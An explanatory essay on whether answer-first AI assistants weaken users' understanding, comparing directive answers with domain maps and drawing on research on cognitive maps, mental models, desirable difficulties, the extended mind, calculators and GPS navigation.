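# Directive AI answers, domain maps and users' own mental models

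## Mental maps, mental models and two ways of answering a question

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can answer the same question in different ways. A *directive answer* gives the result or the next step and little about the surrounding subject. A *domain map* shows the main options, what decides between them, and where the recommended option fits among them. People who ask how to fix something usually want it fixed, and a directive answer is the faster way to do that. But drivers who follow turn-by-turn navigation may never learn the city, and years of using an *answer-first assistant*, which by default supplies a finished answer at once, may similarly leave people with a poor grasp of programming, medicine or law. They may then be less able to notice when an AI system is wrong, which could make these systems harder for humans to supervise.

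Long before either technology existed, psychologists studied the difference between following a route and knowing a place, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

### Routes and maps in the head

In 1948 the American psychologist Edward Tolman published "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". The rival theory at the time held that a rat masters a maze by learning a chain of responses, such as turning left at one corner and right at the next. Tolman thought the rat learned where the food was. In his best-known experiment, reported with colleagues in 1946, rats learned a roundabout path to food. The experimenters then blocked that path and opened a fan of new ones. The most frequently chosen path pointed close to the food, which a memorised chain of turns does not explain.

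The experiment's result is less secure than its fame suggests. According to *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a Korean review, psychology textbooks repeat the result but omit the follow-up studies, and some researchers have wanted to drop the concept altogether. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore argues that later psychologists have also misread the 1948 article by treating it as an early work of their own school. A comparison with AI depends little on the rat experiment. A person's *cognitive map* is a mental picture of a physical place, showing where its landmarks and paths lie relative to one another, and most people have at least a rough one of their own neighbourhood.

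In 1975 Alexander Siegel and Sheldon White divided what people know about a place into three kinds. *Landmark knowledge* is recognising particular places, such as the bakery. *Route knowledge* is knowing a sequence of turns from one point to another, such as left at the bakery, then right at the bank. *Survey knowledge* is knowing the layout of an area well enough to find new routes and shortcuts. Siegel and White believed that people acquire these in stages, with survey knowledge last.

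Kim and Bock (2020), in *Acquisition of landmark, route, and survey knowledge in a wayfinding task*, tested whether people learn landmarks, routes and layout in stages. Sixty young adults on a treadmill walked the same three routes through a virtual city ten times. The routes had 30 points at which they had to choose a direction. After each round they took several tests, including one in which they drew lines from one destination towards the others. All three kinds of knowledge grew from the first round on, though knowledge of the layout started lower than recognition of landmarks and rose less. So people do not have to master the routes before they begin to learn the layout, and a traveller under guidance might pick up some of it along the way.

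What separates route from survey knowledge in practice is how a person copes when something changes. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, used a virtual maze that brings this out. Twelve paths lead away from a central platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the distance. The participant sees two neighbouring paths at a time and has to learn which of the two holds an object. One way is a spatial strategy: the object lies a bit to the right of the pyramids. The other is a learned response: on seeing the pyramids, go left. Both work perfectly. Then the experimenters pair the paths differently and leave the objects where they were, so that a path which used to be the left one of its pair is now the right one. The person who learned a position still finds the object, and the person who learned a turn walks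 the wrong way. (The two strategies also rely on different brain areas, the hippocampus and the caudate nucleus.)

The advantage reverses in a second maze, where the experimenters raise a wall that hides the landscape. The people who relied on landmarks make more errors there than those who learned a sequence.

### A town with nine junctions

Simple arithmetic shows how much a single route leaves out. Suppose a town has nine junctions in three rows of three, with twelve streets connecting neighbouring junctions. A trip can start at any junction and end at any of the other eight, which makes 72 trips, counting each direction separately.

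A newcomer memorises one route from the north-west corner to the south-east corner, going two streets east and then two streets south. The route includes five junctions. From the first, the newcomer can travel forward to four others, from the second to three, and so on, for a total of 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 of the 72 possible trips. Following the route backwards would add ten more, if the newcomer can swap left and right turns and recognise the bakery from the opposite direction.

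A resident who knows the layout has learned all twelve streets, three times as many as the four on the route, and can make all 72 trips, about seven times as many as someone who knows only the route. The gap is wider in a larger town. With ten rows of ten junctions, a corner-to-corner route covers 171 of the 9,900 possible trips. A resident who knows that whole town has learned ten times as many streets as someone who knows only the route, and can make about 58 times as many trips.

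There are six shortest routes between the two corners of the small town, one for each order in which a person can go east twice and south twice. Three of them begin by going east. If workmen dig up that first eastward street, the resident can take one of the other three routes by going south first, and loses no time. The newcomer, whose route starts with that street, is stuck. On an ordinary day they would have arrived together, and an observer could not have told which of them knew the town.

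### From towns to subjects

Skemp (1976), in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, applied this idea to school mathematics. When he stayed in an unfamiliar town, he first learned a few fixed plans, such as how to get from his lodgings to the office and from the office to the refectory. Later he walked around with no destination to build a cognitive map. He thought that pupils learn mathematics in the same two ways. Some learn rules that each work for one kind of problem, which he called instrumental understanding, while others learn why the rules work and how they connect, which he called relational understanding.

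One boy Skemp helped had learned to multiply decimals by dropping the points, multiplying the whole numbers, and then restoring the total number of decimal places. He used the same method for division and got 0.08 for 4.8 divided by 0.6, when the answer is 8. Skemp thought the boy had extended a rule without any way of telling where it stopped applying, and did not consider him stupid.

Skemp favoured relational teaching but acknowledged that rules have advantages. They are easier to learn, bring rewards sooner, and often produce the right answer faster and more reliably, so people who understand the mathematics use them too.

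The relational pupil has a *mental model*, a person's own working picture of how the parts of a subject relate, good enough to predict and to handle new cases. A cognitive map is a mental model of a place. Skemp relied heavily on classroom stories to argue for the value of such models. Kieras and Bovair (1983) ran an experiment, described in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, in which forty people learned ten procedures for making a light flash on a panel of switches and buttons, including what to do when the panel malfunctioned. Half first studied an account of how the device worked. It was supposedly a *Star Trek* weapon in which power flowed through a booster into two accumulators and from there to the gun. The other half learned by rote, but both groups received the same training in the procedures.

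Across three later tests, the model group used a correct procedure 80% of the time, against 67% for the rote group. The groups differed more in their use of shortcuts. Kieras and Bovair had put needless steps into some of the procedures, and a week later the model group skipped them in 48% of the cases where that was possible, compared with 16% for the rote group.

Studying the model took 1,141 seconds on average and saved only about 760 seconds of training afterwards. People in the model group also more often concluded wrongly that the device could not fire, and never pressed the button. Kieras and Bovair hypothesized that a model helps only if a person can work out from it what to do. They did not think deep knowledge was what mattered, since almost anyone can make a telephone call but hardly anyone knows how the network works. The same test is useful for a domain map, because it would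 rule out plenty of background information.

### One question, answered twice

Take a question of the sort that assistants receive every day: "My Python program makes 200 web requests and is slow. What should I do?" A directive answer could be this:

> Use a thread pool. Replace your loop with `ThreadPoolExecutor(max_workers=20)` and hand it your download function.

This is good advice. Suppose each request takes 0.3 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for a distant server. Making 200 requests one after another would take a minute. Threads are parts of a program that can wait at the same time, so a program with twenty threads would finish in ten rounds, or about three seconds.

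A domain map could be this:

> Programs are slow because they wait or because they compute. Yours is almost certainly waiting for servers, so it would run faster if the requests waited at the same time. A pool of twenty threads does that with little change to your code and is the best choice here. Asynchronous code also does it and is worthwhile for many thousands of requests, but it means more rewriting. If the program were busy computing, neither would help much, and you would want several processes or a faster method. You can tell which case you have by checking whether the processor is busy while the program runs. Servers may reject your requests if you send too many at once.

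Either reply fixes the program. The following week the same user has a program that analyses 200 long texts already on the disk. Each takes 0.3 seconds of pure Python computation, so the job again takes a minute. Like Skemp's boy with the decimals, the reader of the directive answer reuses a rule that worked before, and tries a thread pool. Standard Python runs the code of only one thread at a time, so the job still takes a minute. The reader of the map sees that the processor is busy, splits the work among four processes on a four-core machine, and finishes in about fifteen seconds.

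The two readers would compare differently on other follow-up problems. If the new job is 300 requests to the same site, both can do it, and the first reader may well finish sooner. If the server begins to refuse requests, the second reader knows a likely cause and can try a smaller pool. If the problem is an expired security certificate, neither reply helps. The second reader also has an advantage only if they read and understood the map, and they could easily have copied "twenty threads" and skipped the rest.

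The second reply is longer, but a long reply can still be directive. A reply with fifteen numbered steps and a comment on every line of code might never mention that programs can be slow for another reason. A map can also be short: "Your program is waiting, not computing, so use threads; for computing you would need processes." This sentence gives a recommendation, the main alternative and how to choose between them. It also shows that one reply can contain both an instruction and a map. An assistant could put the instruction in the first line and the map underneath.

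### Caulfield's proposal

Mike Caulfield, who studies how people judge information online, proposed something similar in *The Atlantic* in May 2025, after OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it made the chatbot flatter users too much. In *AI Is Not Your Friend*, Caulfield (2025) argued that less flattery would not fix the deeper fault, which was that chatbots offered opinions at all. He borrowed the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that language models are a "cultural technology", like print or the search engine, through which people reach what other people know. His rule was "no answers from nowhere". A chatbot asked to judge a haiku would explain how a formalist and an experimental poet would each see it, with links to examples of both. Asked about a business idea, it would set out investors' usual objections and cases in which investors had been wrong. The user would receive a map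 of human knowledge and opinion and find a way through it.

Caulfield himself drew the comparison with navigation. He wrote that traditional maps showed how a whole city fitted together, while many people who rely on turn-by-turn directions still do not understand their city's geography years after moving there. He cited no study for this, and allowed that the trade-off may be acceptable for driving.

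He was criticizing flattery and machine opinion, and he raised loss of skill only through the analogy. His map also differs from a domain map because it shows who holds which view. A chatbot could cite the Python manual for the thread pool and still give a purely directive answer, whereas the distinction between waiting and computing is useful to a programmer regardless of who first drew it. The two kinds of map are most alike on contested questions, such as how to invest or what makes a good poem, where much of what a newcomer needs to learn is who disagrees with whom, and why.

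### With the aid and without it

Both readers of the slow-program answers will probably get everything fixed while they have an assistant, because the first can ask again. This is *assisted performance*, how well a person does while the aid is available. *Unaided performance* is how well the same person does once the aid is gone. High assisted performance is weak evidence of high unaided performance, just as arriving on time is weak evidence that a driver knows the town.

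*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) builds a mathematical theory around unaided performance. Krakauer calls a tool complementary if the user gains competence that persists when the tool is gone, as with a map or an abacus. A competitive tool, such as satellite navigation, leaves its user more dependent and less able alone. Language models are complementary when users reconstruct and check the output, and competitive when users accept it uncritically. On this account, the form of a reply only partly determines its effect on the user, because a person can interrogate a directive answer.

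Poor unaided performance has two possible histories. *Missed learning* is knowledge that a person never acquired because an aid did the work. *Deskilling* is the decline of an ability that the person already had. Writers on medicine worry about both, under various names: *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* has "never-skilling" for missed learning, and Natali and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, prefer "upskilling inhibition". Krakauer's equation for the growth of competence keeps the two apart. With C for competence, on a scale from 0 to 1, it reads:

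dC/dt = r(1 − x)(C_max − C) − μxC

Psychologists call handing work to a tool cognitive offloading, and x is the share of the work that the user offloads. C_max is the most that a user can learn with the tool, close to 1 for a map and low for a device that hides its workings, and r and μ set the speeds of learning and decay. The first term is learning, and its reduction as x grows is missed learning. The second term is deskilling, which is zero for someone with no competence to lose. If a complete beginner hands over all the work, C stays at 0, while an expert who does the same at C = 0.8 begins to lose competence at a rate of 0.8μ.

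Deskilling and missed learning require different evidence. To show deskilling, researchers have to measure the same people before and after a period of relying on the aid, while missed learning requires a comparison with similar people who learned without it. A low score after a month of using an assistant is not enough to show either.

Missed learning is a problem for experienced professionals as well as students. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that an experienced doctor may have a weak grasp of one particular presentation of a disease, which makes the doctor a beginner in that area. A programmer with twenty years' experience who first encounters asynchronous code through an assistant's finished answers is in the same position.

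## Three views of what answer-first assistants do to understanding

A programmer who picks up asynchronous code from an assistant's finished answers may have it running in a morning, but informed people disagree about whether the programmer has lost anything. On the *erosion view*, every finished answer replaces work that would have taught the programmer something, and the losses add up. On the *trade view*, the programmer gives up a little knowledge to save a lot of time, which is usually worthwhile. On the *division-of-labour view*, the effect depends on how much of the thinking the programmer did.

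### The erosion view

1. People build lasting knowledge through effort. They try to recall something, attempt a solution, and correct what went wrong.
2. A ready answer removes that effort.
3. Users do not notice what they have missed, because a fluent answer feels like understanding and the task got done.
4. Users grow accustomed to instant help, so working alone feels harder and they do less of it.
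5. After years of this, people know less than they would have known, and are less inclined to put that right.

The claim about effort comes from research on memory. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, Bjork and Bjork (2011) distinguish two strengths of every memory. Storage strength is how firmly the memory connects with other things a person knows. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind at the moment, and it alone determines present performance. The more easily something comes to mind, the less storage strength a person gains by going over it again. Someone who reads the name of Mongolia's capital twice in a minute gets almost nothing from the second reading, but gets a good deal from managing to recall the name a week later, when it is half forgotten.

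Conditions that slow people down now can therefore help them later. Robert Bjork named these conditions *desirable difficulties* in 1994. They include spreading out study sessions, mixing topics, and taking a test instead of rereading the chapter. In one experiment that Bjork and Bjork describe, people learned formulas for the volumes of solids such as a truncated cone, practising either one solid at a time or all of them mixed up. A week later, the mixed group solved 63% of new problems and the other group solved 20%. In another experiment, eight-year-olds threw beanbags at a target they could not see while throwing. Half practised at three feet and half at other distances. When the experimenters tested everyone at three feet, the children who had never practised at that distance did better.

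Those experiments support the erosion view only indirectly, because nobody in them received a finished answer. The most directly relevant finding is the *generation effect*: in the long run, people benefit more from producing an answer or a procedure themselves than from being shown it. Bjork and Bjork conclude that anyone who looks up something they could have worked out wastes a good chance to learn. Answer-first assistants encourage this kind of lookup throughout the day.

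But the conclusion applies only to what a person could have worked out. Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, stress that many difficulties are bad for learning, and that even a good one becomes bad if the learner lacks the background to cope with it. The learner has to be able to succeed, or at least to recall something relevant that makes later study more useful. A person who has never programmed would gain little from an afternoon of guessing at thread pools. The erosion view is stronger for someone who could nearly have found the answer alone.

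In the same theory, Bjork and Bjork hold that unused knowledge stays in memory but becomes hard to reach, and that people regain access faster when storage strength is high. If so, an expert who is out of practice should recover faster than a newcomer can learn, and missed learning would be harder to repair than deskilling.

On the erosion view, people put up with this loss because they cannot feel it. Rereading a page makes it familiar, and readers mistake the familiarity for understanding. Good performance misleads them too. Kornell and Bjork showed people six paintings by each of twelve artists, grouping some artists' work together and scattering the rest. People later recognised new paintings more reliably when the artist's work had been scattered, yet most thought grouping had helped more. In a study of keystroke patterns, people who had practised one pattern at a time greatly overestimated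 how well they would do the next day, while those with mixed practice predicted their scores quite closely.

According to Soderstrom and Bjork's review *Learning versus performance* (2015), performance during training is often an unreliable sign of lasting learning. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), Maier, Schwabe and colleagues add that a fluent AI explanation can make learners feel they understand a method before they have applied it themselves.

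The part of the argument about expecting instant help comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They ask the reader to imagine mentoring a student who wants the solution to one coding problem after another. Eventually the mentor stops to talk with the student about what learning involves. Liu and colleagues argue that good collaborators consider the other person's long-term growth and know when not to help. They call AI assistants short-sighted collaborators because companies optimise them for instant, complete responses and the assistants rarely refuse except on safety grounds.

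Liu and colleagues suggest two ways in which answer-first assistants could make people less persistent. First, the assistants could change people's sense of how long a task should take. When an assistant finishes in ten seconds, twenty minutes of unaided work starts to feel too long. The person then hands over the next task too, which shifts the expectation further. Second, people who never work through a problem alone do not find out what they are capable of, so they have less reason to keep going when they get stuck. No single request seems harmful, and by the time the damage shows, it may be hard to reverse. In the experiments, people who had lost access to an assistant did worse and often gave up sooner. Liu and colleagues offer the two mechanisms as possible explanations, but did not test either one separately.

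This argument relies heavily on the comparison with a mentor, which fits users who want to learn, as a student does, better than those who only want a problem solved. Someone who calls a plumber about a leaking pipe, for example, wants the leak stopped and would find advice about perseverance annoying.

### The trade view

1. People have always done part of their thinking with things outside their heads, such as pen and paper.
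2. If a tool is reliably there, the fair measure of a person's ability includes the tool.
3. Handing over routine work frees time and attention, and lets some people do things that they could never do alone.
4. The abilities that fade are mostly ones that people no longer need often.
5. So the gains usually exceed the losses, and a drop in unaided performance is no reason for alarm.

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) provides much of the philosophical basis for this view. One of its examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about a second, or on the screen with a button, which takes about 0.3 seconds including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant did the rotating, most people would call it thinking. Clark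 and Chalmers saw no reason to treat the on-screen rotation differently just because it happens outside the skull.

They then applied the idea to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

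Clark and Chalmers argue that a resource such as the notebook only needs to be available when a person wants it. Someone could take the notebook away, whereas the brain's abilities travel with their owner, and Clark and Chalmers grant that these portable resources are interesting in their own right. But brains also fail, in sleep or after too much to drink, and nobody thinks that Inga's beliefs vanish when she dozes off. On this reasoning, an unaided test examines someone with part of their mind missing, so a low score is to be expected, just as an accountant would work more slowly without a spreadsheet.

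An AI assistant can be compared with Otto's notebook on the four features that Clark and Chalmers said made his case a clear one. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he accepts that information automatically, and he consciously endorsed it at some earlier time, which is why it is there. They thought the fourth feature might not be essential. In 1998 they also thought the Internet would probably fail on several counts, unless a person were unusually trusting and reliant on computers. Many people now come close to that description. They nearly always have a phone with an assistant within reach, and some users accept its answers without checking them.

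An assistant differs from Otto's notebook on the fourth feature. Otto wrote the address himself, after learning it. When an assistant composes a new answer about asynchronous code, the user has never seen it, let alone endorsed it. If the user accepts it automatically, as Otto does with his notebook, nobody has checked it. So the argument works well for a file of one's own notes but less well for an answer-first assistant.

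Clark has remained hopeful about AI. In an interview that Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, quotes on his website, he expects people to extend their minds routinely with more personalised forms of it, provided that they properly integrate the outside information with what the brain knows. He does not treat every outside store as part of a mind, however. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built "Digital Andy", a language model that looks up passages from 58 of Clark's publications before it answers. Its answers draw on that store, and they still concluded that Digital Andy did not qualify as an extended AI system. (Their question was about the model's own boundaries, and left its users' minds aside.)

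*The AI extended student mind*, an opinion piece by a teacher of philosophy of mind, reports that first-year students who had studied Clark and Chalmers called ChatGPT a useful extension of their minds. Some prospective students complained that banning it made a hard education needlessly harder. The teacher replied that ChatGPT often removes the struggle altogether, and that some deliberate inefficiency is what makes education meaningful. The students and the teacher could both be right, because Clark and Chalmers described what can count as part of a mind but did not say which abilities a student should build before relying on a tool.

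The practical case comes from defenders of satellite navigation, such as the geographer Jennifer Bernstein. In *Yes, GPS apps make you worse at navigating*, she agrees that the apps weaken this skill but thinks people should accept the loss. She treats the apps as a prosthesis, an idea from the geographer Robert Downs, and suspects their critics of nostalgia for a simpler time that they have partly imagined. The apps let people with impaired sight find their own way. They also attract people who already doubt their sense of direction, so the apps may not be the only reason heavy users know a town poorly, though Bernstein thinks relying on them makes the problem worse.

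Zeynep Tufekci, who studies technology and society, made a more personal case in Scientific American's *Your Brain on Google Maps* in 2019. She grew up in Istanbul, where people rarely used street names and house numbers followed no order, so travellers went from landmark to landmark, asking for directions. In American suburbs there was often nobody to ask, and she was always getting lost. Even after many years in a small town, she used Google Maps almost every day. It gave her the confidence to travel more, and she believed that her navigation had improved somewhat as a result. This is one person's impression, but a simple before-and-after comparison can miss that without the app, she would have made fewer trips from which to learn.

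Tufekci also mentions the calculator, which is probably the favourite precedent of people who hold the trade view. She expects that people's arithmetic has slipped a little, but thinks they have gained more than they lost. Research on schools is even more favourable to calculators. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons kept their pencil-and-paper skills, except in the fourth grade, where average pupils' skills seemed to suffer. In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies and found no sign that calculators held back mathematical skills.

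Those pupils' teachers also made them do sums by hand, while an adult with an AI assistant usually has no such lessons. A calculator also leaves its user to decide what to calculate. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that earlier machines took over the lower levels of mental work and schools responded by teaching the higher ones. Students now hand over the higher ones too. In 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, the kinds of thinking students delegated most were creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%). Liu and colleagues worry instead that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, however good the calculator.

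### When the trade pays

The trade view implies a simple rule. Let *a* be the number of times a person uses the aid and *s* the minutes it saves each time. Let *u* be the number of times the person has to manage without it, and *l* the extra minutes each of those occasions costs because the person never learned the subject or has forgotten it. Relying on the aid pays if

a × s > u × l

In an invented example, a driver makes 100 trips with navigation and saves 5 minutes on each, or 500 minutes in all. On 4 other trips the phone is dead, and the driver takes 40 minutes longer on each than someone who knows the town, losing 160 minutes. The driver is still 340 minutes ahead, and would be 20 minutes ahead even if the phone were dead on 12 trips. Anyone who thinks drivers should learn the town regardless has to explain what is wrong with this calculation.

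This may be fine for ordinary driving, where drivers always find out when they are lost. But suppose a person asks an assistant 100 questions, again saving 5 minutes on each, and 4 of the answers are wrong. If the person spots all four and spends 40 minutes correcting each, the net saving is the same 340 minutes. Now suppose the person misses one of the four and loses ten hours to it later. The errors then take up 3 × 40 + 600 = 720 minutes, which leaves the person 220 minutes behind. Until they discover the missed error, they count 500 minutes saved and 120 spent on corrections, and believe the assistant has saved them 380 minutes.

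A user who understands the subject is more likely to spot a wrong answer, so the harm from a mistake depends partly on what the user knows. The rule doesn't account for this. The knowledge the user gave up to save time might have limited the harm from the fourth mistake.

The sum also goes wrong when the loss falls on someone else. A programmer might save 500 minutes by pasting in code that nobody on the team understands, and the colleague who maintains it might then lose 800. Together they would be 300 minutes worse off, but the programmer sees only the saving and has no reason to stop. Fan cites economists who model a slower version of this, in which a firm automates its entry-level tasks and its junior staff lose the work that used to teach them unwritten skills. The firm saves money this year, but the juniors lose out later, and so may anyone who needs experienced staff in ten years'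 time.

Time is sometimes the wrong measure. Bernstein describes Inuit travellers who find their way across featureless snow by the shape of the drifts and the direction of the wind. A device failure that delays a commuter by forty minutes could kill someone travelling there, and no amount of time saved would make up for that.

### The division-of-labour view

1. People learn from the thinking that they do themselves.
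2. An assistant can take over that thinking or leave it with the user, and the same reply can do either, depending on what the user does with it.
3. Designers can shift the balance by changing the form of help.
4. So assistants weaken understanding when they take over the thinking that the user needed to practise, and can strengthen it when they leave that thinking to the user and help with the rest.

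This view combines the erosion view's account of learning with the trade view's point that handing work over can be sensible. Maier and colleagues state the common ground, which is that offloading is not harmful in itself and can free a person's attention for the part that matters. A student who lets software draw the graphs loses little if they are learning to design experiments, but misses the lesson if they are learning to draw graphs.

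Fan offers the most careful version, in a framework that uses separate symbols for things people tend to conflate. Z is the form of help the system is set to give, from finished answers through hints and feedback to an evaluation of the user's own attempt. A is the share of the thinking the user does. Y is the immediate output, such as an essay or a program. K₀ and K₁ are the person's unaided ability before and after a period of using the tool, including how well the knowledge lasts and whether it carries over to new problems. The change in unaided ability is ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

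Two users of the same answer-first assistant show why the symbols need to be separate. The scores in this table are invented.

| | A user who pastes in the answer | A user who tries first, then compares |
|---|---|---|
| Z, form of help | Finished answers | Finished answers |
| A, thinking done by the user | Almost none | Planning, a first attempt, checking |
| Y, immediate output | Working program | Working program |
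| K₀, unaided score before | 4 out of 10 | 4 out of 10 |
| K₁, unaided score after | 4 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| ΔK, change | 0 | +3 |

The two users' programs look equally good and their assistant settings were the same, so neither would show a difference in how much they learned. Fan notes that the mismatch between settings and learning can also run the other way, since a person can click through hints without thinking. A is also not a single quantity. A user might leave the planning and writing to the assistant and still do all the checking, so Fan prefers a profile covering planning, generation, monitoring, verification and correction.

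Fan also distinguishes people using an ability they already have, which she calls the stock state, from people still forming one, like the experienced programmer who is new to asynchronous code. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, mostly from skilled work, which contain tasks and outputs but no later tests of what the users can do alone. Controlled studies do test that, but on at most about a thousand people at a time. Fan therefore claims only that nobody has shown that AI is eroding skills across the population, and that existing measurements are not enough to show it or rule it out.

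The view that everything depends on the user's thinking could easily explain away any result, by assuming that people who learned were thinking and people who didn't learn were not. To test it, researchers have to measure the user's share of the thinking (A) separately from the form of help and the final score. Fan admits that this has hardly begun. In the studies she reviews, experimenters randomly assigned the form of help in three cases and the user's share of the thinking in none. People who ask an assistant for explanations may already be more motivated or more able.

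She also says in advance what would count against each side. Harm would mean that people who leave most of the producing and checking to the assistant later remember less and cope worse with new problems. The effect should grow with use, remain after correcting for who chooses to use AI this way, recur at other sites, and match experimental results. Benefit would mean that people who keep the thinking for themselves save time and do at least as well unaided as they otherwise would have. Fan expects to find a mixture of harm and benefit.

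Teachers drew a related distinction long before chatbots. Research on help-seeking, as Maier and colleagues summarise it, separates *instrumental* requests, for just enough help to carry on with the problem, from *executive* requests, which hand over the solution. "How do I find a common denominator?" is instrumental. "What is 5/6 minus 1/3?" is executive if the point of the exercise is to learn subtraction, and perfectly reasonable if the person is halving a recipe. (The word is an unlucky one here. Skemp used "instrumental" for knowing rules without reasons, which is close to what an executive request produces.)

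The kind of request does not determine the kind of reply. The person with the slow Python program made an executive request by asking what to do, and could have received either a directive answer or a domain map. A map gives such a person a chance to learn something they did not ask for. Withholding the answer altogether may be worse, since Maier and colleagues cite evidence that this discourages weaker learners and that users find ways round the restriction.

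### Where the views part

Much of the quarrel comes down to five questions that evidence could in principle answer.

1. Is the loss real? The erosion view predicts that people who had an assistant will do worse alone than similar people who learned without one. The division-of-labour view predicts this mainly for people who handed over the thinking. The trade view can live with either result, although a finding of no loss would make its case much easier.

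2. Does the loss outlast the session? Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the assistant away, following sessions of about a quarter of an hour, and say they do not know whether the effect would survive for hours or days. The Bjorks' theory suggests why the delay matters. A temporary dip in how easily something comes to mind should pass with a little practice. Knowledge that a person never stored will be just as absent next month.

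3. Does it spread beyond the task? The arguments for erosion disagree among themselves here. If the generation effect is the whole story, a person who asks for a fraction sum misses some practice with fractions and nothing else. If instant answers change how long people expect thinking to take, the same person may also give up sooner on a tax form or a difficult book.

4. Can design prevent it? Fan's hypothesis is that, with the same underlying model, hints and feedback will leave people at least as able as finished answers do, at some cost to how well they perform during the session. Liu and colleagues think that measures such as an assistant which asks questions, or limits on the time people spend with it, will be "band-aids", because the temptation to hand over the work remains. They want developers to change what assistants are optimised for.

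5. Will anyone need the lost knowledge? For a driver with a charged phone and a spare battery, probably not often. The trade view tends to picture the need arising when the tool is missing, and tools are missing less and less. But a person may also need to know a subject when the assistant is present, working normally, and wrong. A more reliable connection does nothing for that person, who has to recognise the mistake before they can look for help with it.

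## Does following GPS directions weaken knowledge of places?

Satellite navigation sometimes gives wrong directions, and some drivers have followed them into danger, as Wilmer, Sherman and Chein point out in *Smartphones and Cognition* (2017). A driver who already knows the area is more likely to notice an error. Psychologists have studied GPS, the satellite system behind car navigation and phone maps, for about twenty years, so their results are a natural first test of the erosion view.

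Researchers have asked two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether people learn less about a town when a device guides them through it, which would be missed learning. The second is whether years of guidance leave people less able to find their way anywhere, which would be deskilling. A tourist who follows an app around Lisbon for a weekend may come home knowing little about Lisbon but still be as good as ever at learning the layout of Porto.

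### Learning a place under guidance

Burnett and Lee (2005), in *The Effect of Vehicle Navigation Systems on the Formation of Cognitive Maps*, objected to how earlier researchers had studied the effect of navigation systems. Some had shown people videos instead of letting them drive. Others had tested people repeatedly, which gave them a reason to learn the area that is absent in ordinary driving. In their own study, experienced drivers steered through a virtual neighbourhood with buildings, trees, signs and pedestrians.

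In a study by Wilmer and colleagues, half the drivers studied a map for as long as they liked, then tried to reach the destination by the most direct route. The other half had 20 seconds with the map, then followed spoken directions. Afterwards, everyone tried to pick out screenshots of scenes they had passed, put the scenes in order, and sketch a map. The drivers who had followed spoken directions did worse at recognising and ordering the scenes, and their maps were simpler and more fragmented.

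Besides the voice, the groups differed in how long they saw a map. Someone who studies a map for several minutes will probably draw a better one than someone who sees it for 20 seconds, even without driving anywhere. Map study explains the recognition scores less well, because a map does not show what a shopfront looks like, so those scores are better evidence that the guided drivers took in less of the street. Burnett and Lee presented their data as preliminary.

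Three years later Toru Ishikawa and colleagues asked 66 people to each find six destinations on foot in a real city, as Jarrett (2008) describes in *Don't ditch your paper maps just yet*. The routes were 157 to 325 yards long, with three turns each. Twenty-two people carried a phone with GPS, 23 carried an A4 map, and 21 first walked the routes with a researcher and then had to find the way alone. The GPS group stopped more often than the map group, and walked further and more slowly.

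The GPS group also knew less about the routes afterwards, but accounts of the experiment differ on which group they were compared with. Jarrett's summary suggests that they drew worse sketches than the map users. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, a review of the field, and Dahmani and Bohbot both report that they knew less than the people who had first walked the routes with a researcher. Those people walked the routes twice and had to recall the turns the second time, and the Bjorks' work on memory suggests that recalling something helps people retain it. So the experiment shows that people learn less from following a phone once than from following a person and then finding the way alone. It is weaker evidence that people learn less from a phone than from a paper map.

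The finding also partly reflects the phones of 2008. Ishikawa's team thought that people were unfamiliar with the technology and that the screen was often too small to show both the walker and the destination. They suspected that the constantly updating display kept people looking down.

Ishikawa compared GPS with paper maps again in 2019, this time with the same people using both. With GPS, they took longer, walked further, and stopped and strayed more often, but afterwards they estimated directions about as well as they did after using paper maps. These results don't fit the expectation that a tool helps people during a task but weakens what they know afterwards.

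### Six experiments that split evenly

Miola and colleagues found six experiments that compared what GPS users and other people knew about a place. Researchers usually test this knowledge by asking people to draw a map or point towards places they cannot see. GPS users did worse in two experiments, better in two, and no differently in two.

Both experiments that favoured GPS are weak evidence for it, so the even split doesn't necessarily mean that there is no effect. In one, by Johansson and colleagues, people could still use the GPS while they estimated directions, so the researchers measured assisted performance. In the other, by Sönmez and Önder, GPS users drew more paths on their maps but did no better on landmarks or junctions. The comparison group in that experiment had also received guidance, by asking other people for directions.

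Fajnerová and colleagues ran one of the two experiments that found no difference, but they studied three months of GPS use, so their result bears more on deskilling than on learning one place. Of the other three experiments, Ishikawa's in 2008 found that walkers did worse with GPS, while Ishikawa's in 2019 found no difference. In the third, by Münzer and colleagues, people who followed route instructions learned the layout less well than those who used a map or a compass.

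Other experiments had similar results to Burnett and Lee's. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated driving task in which spoken turn-by-turn directions made people worse at recognising scenes and slower to repeat the route without help. In other virtual environments, people with a GPS-like aid remembered fewer landmarks and were worse at placing them on a map.

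People probably learn less about a place when a device chooses the turns for them. The evidence is strongest that they notice less along the way. It is weaker that they learn less about the layout, because those results depend heavily on what the comparison group was doing.

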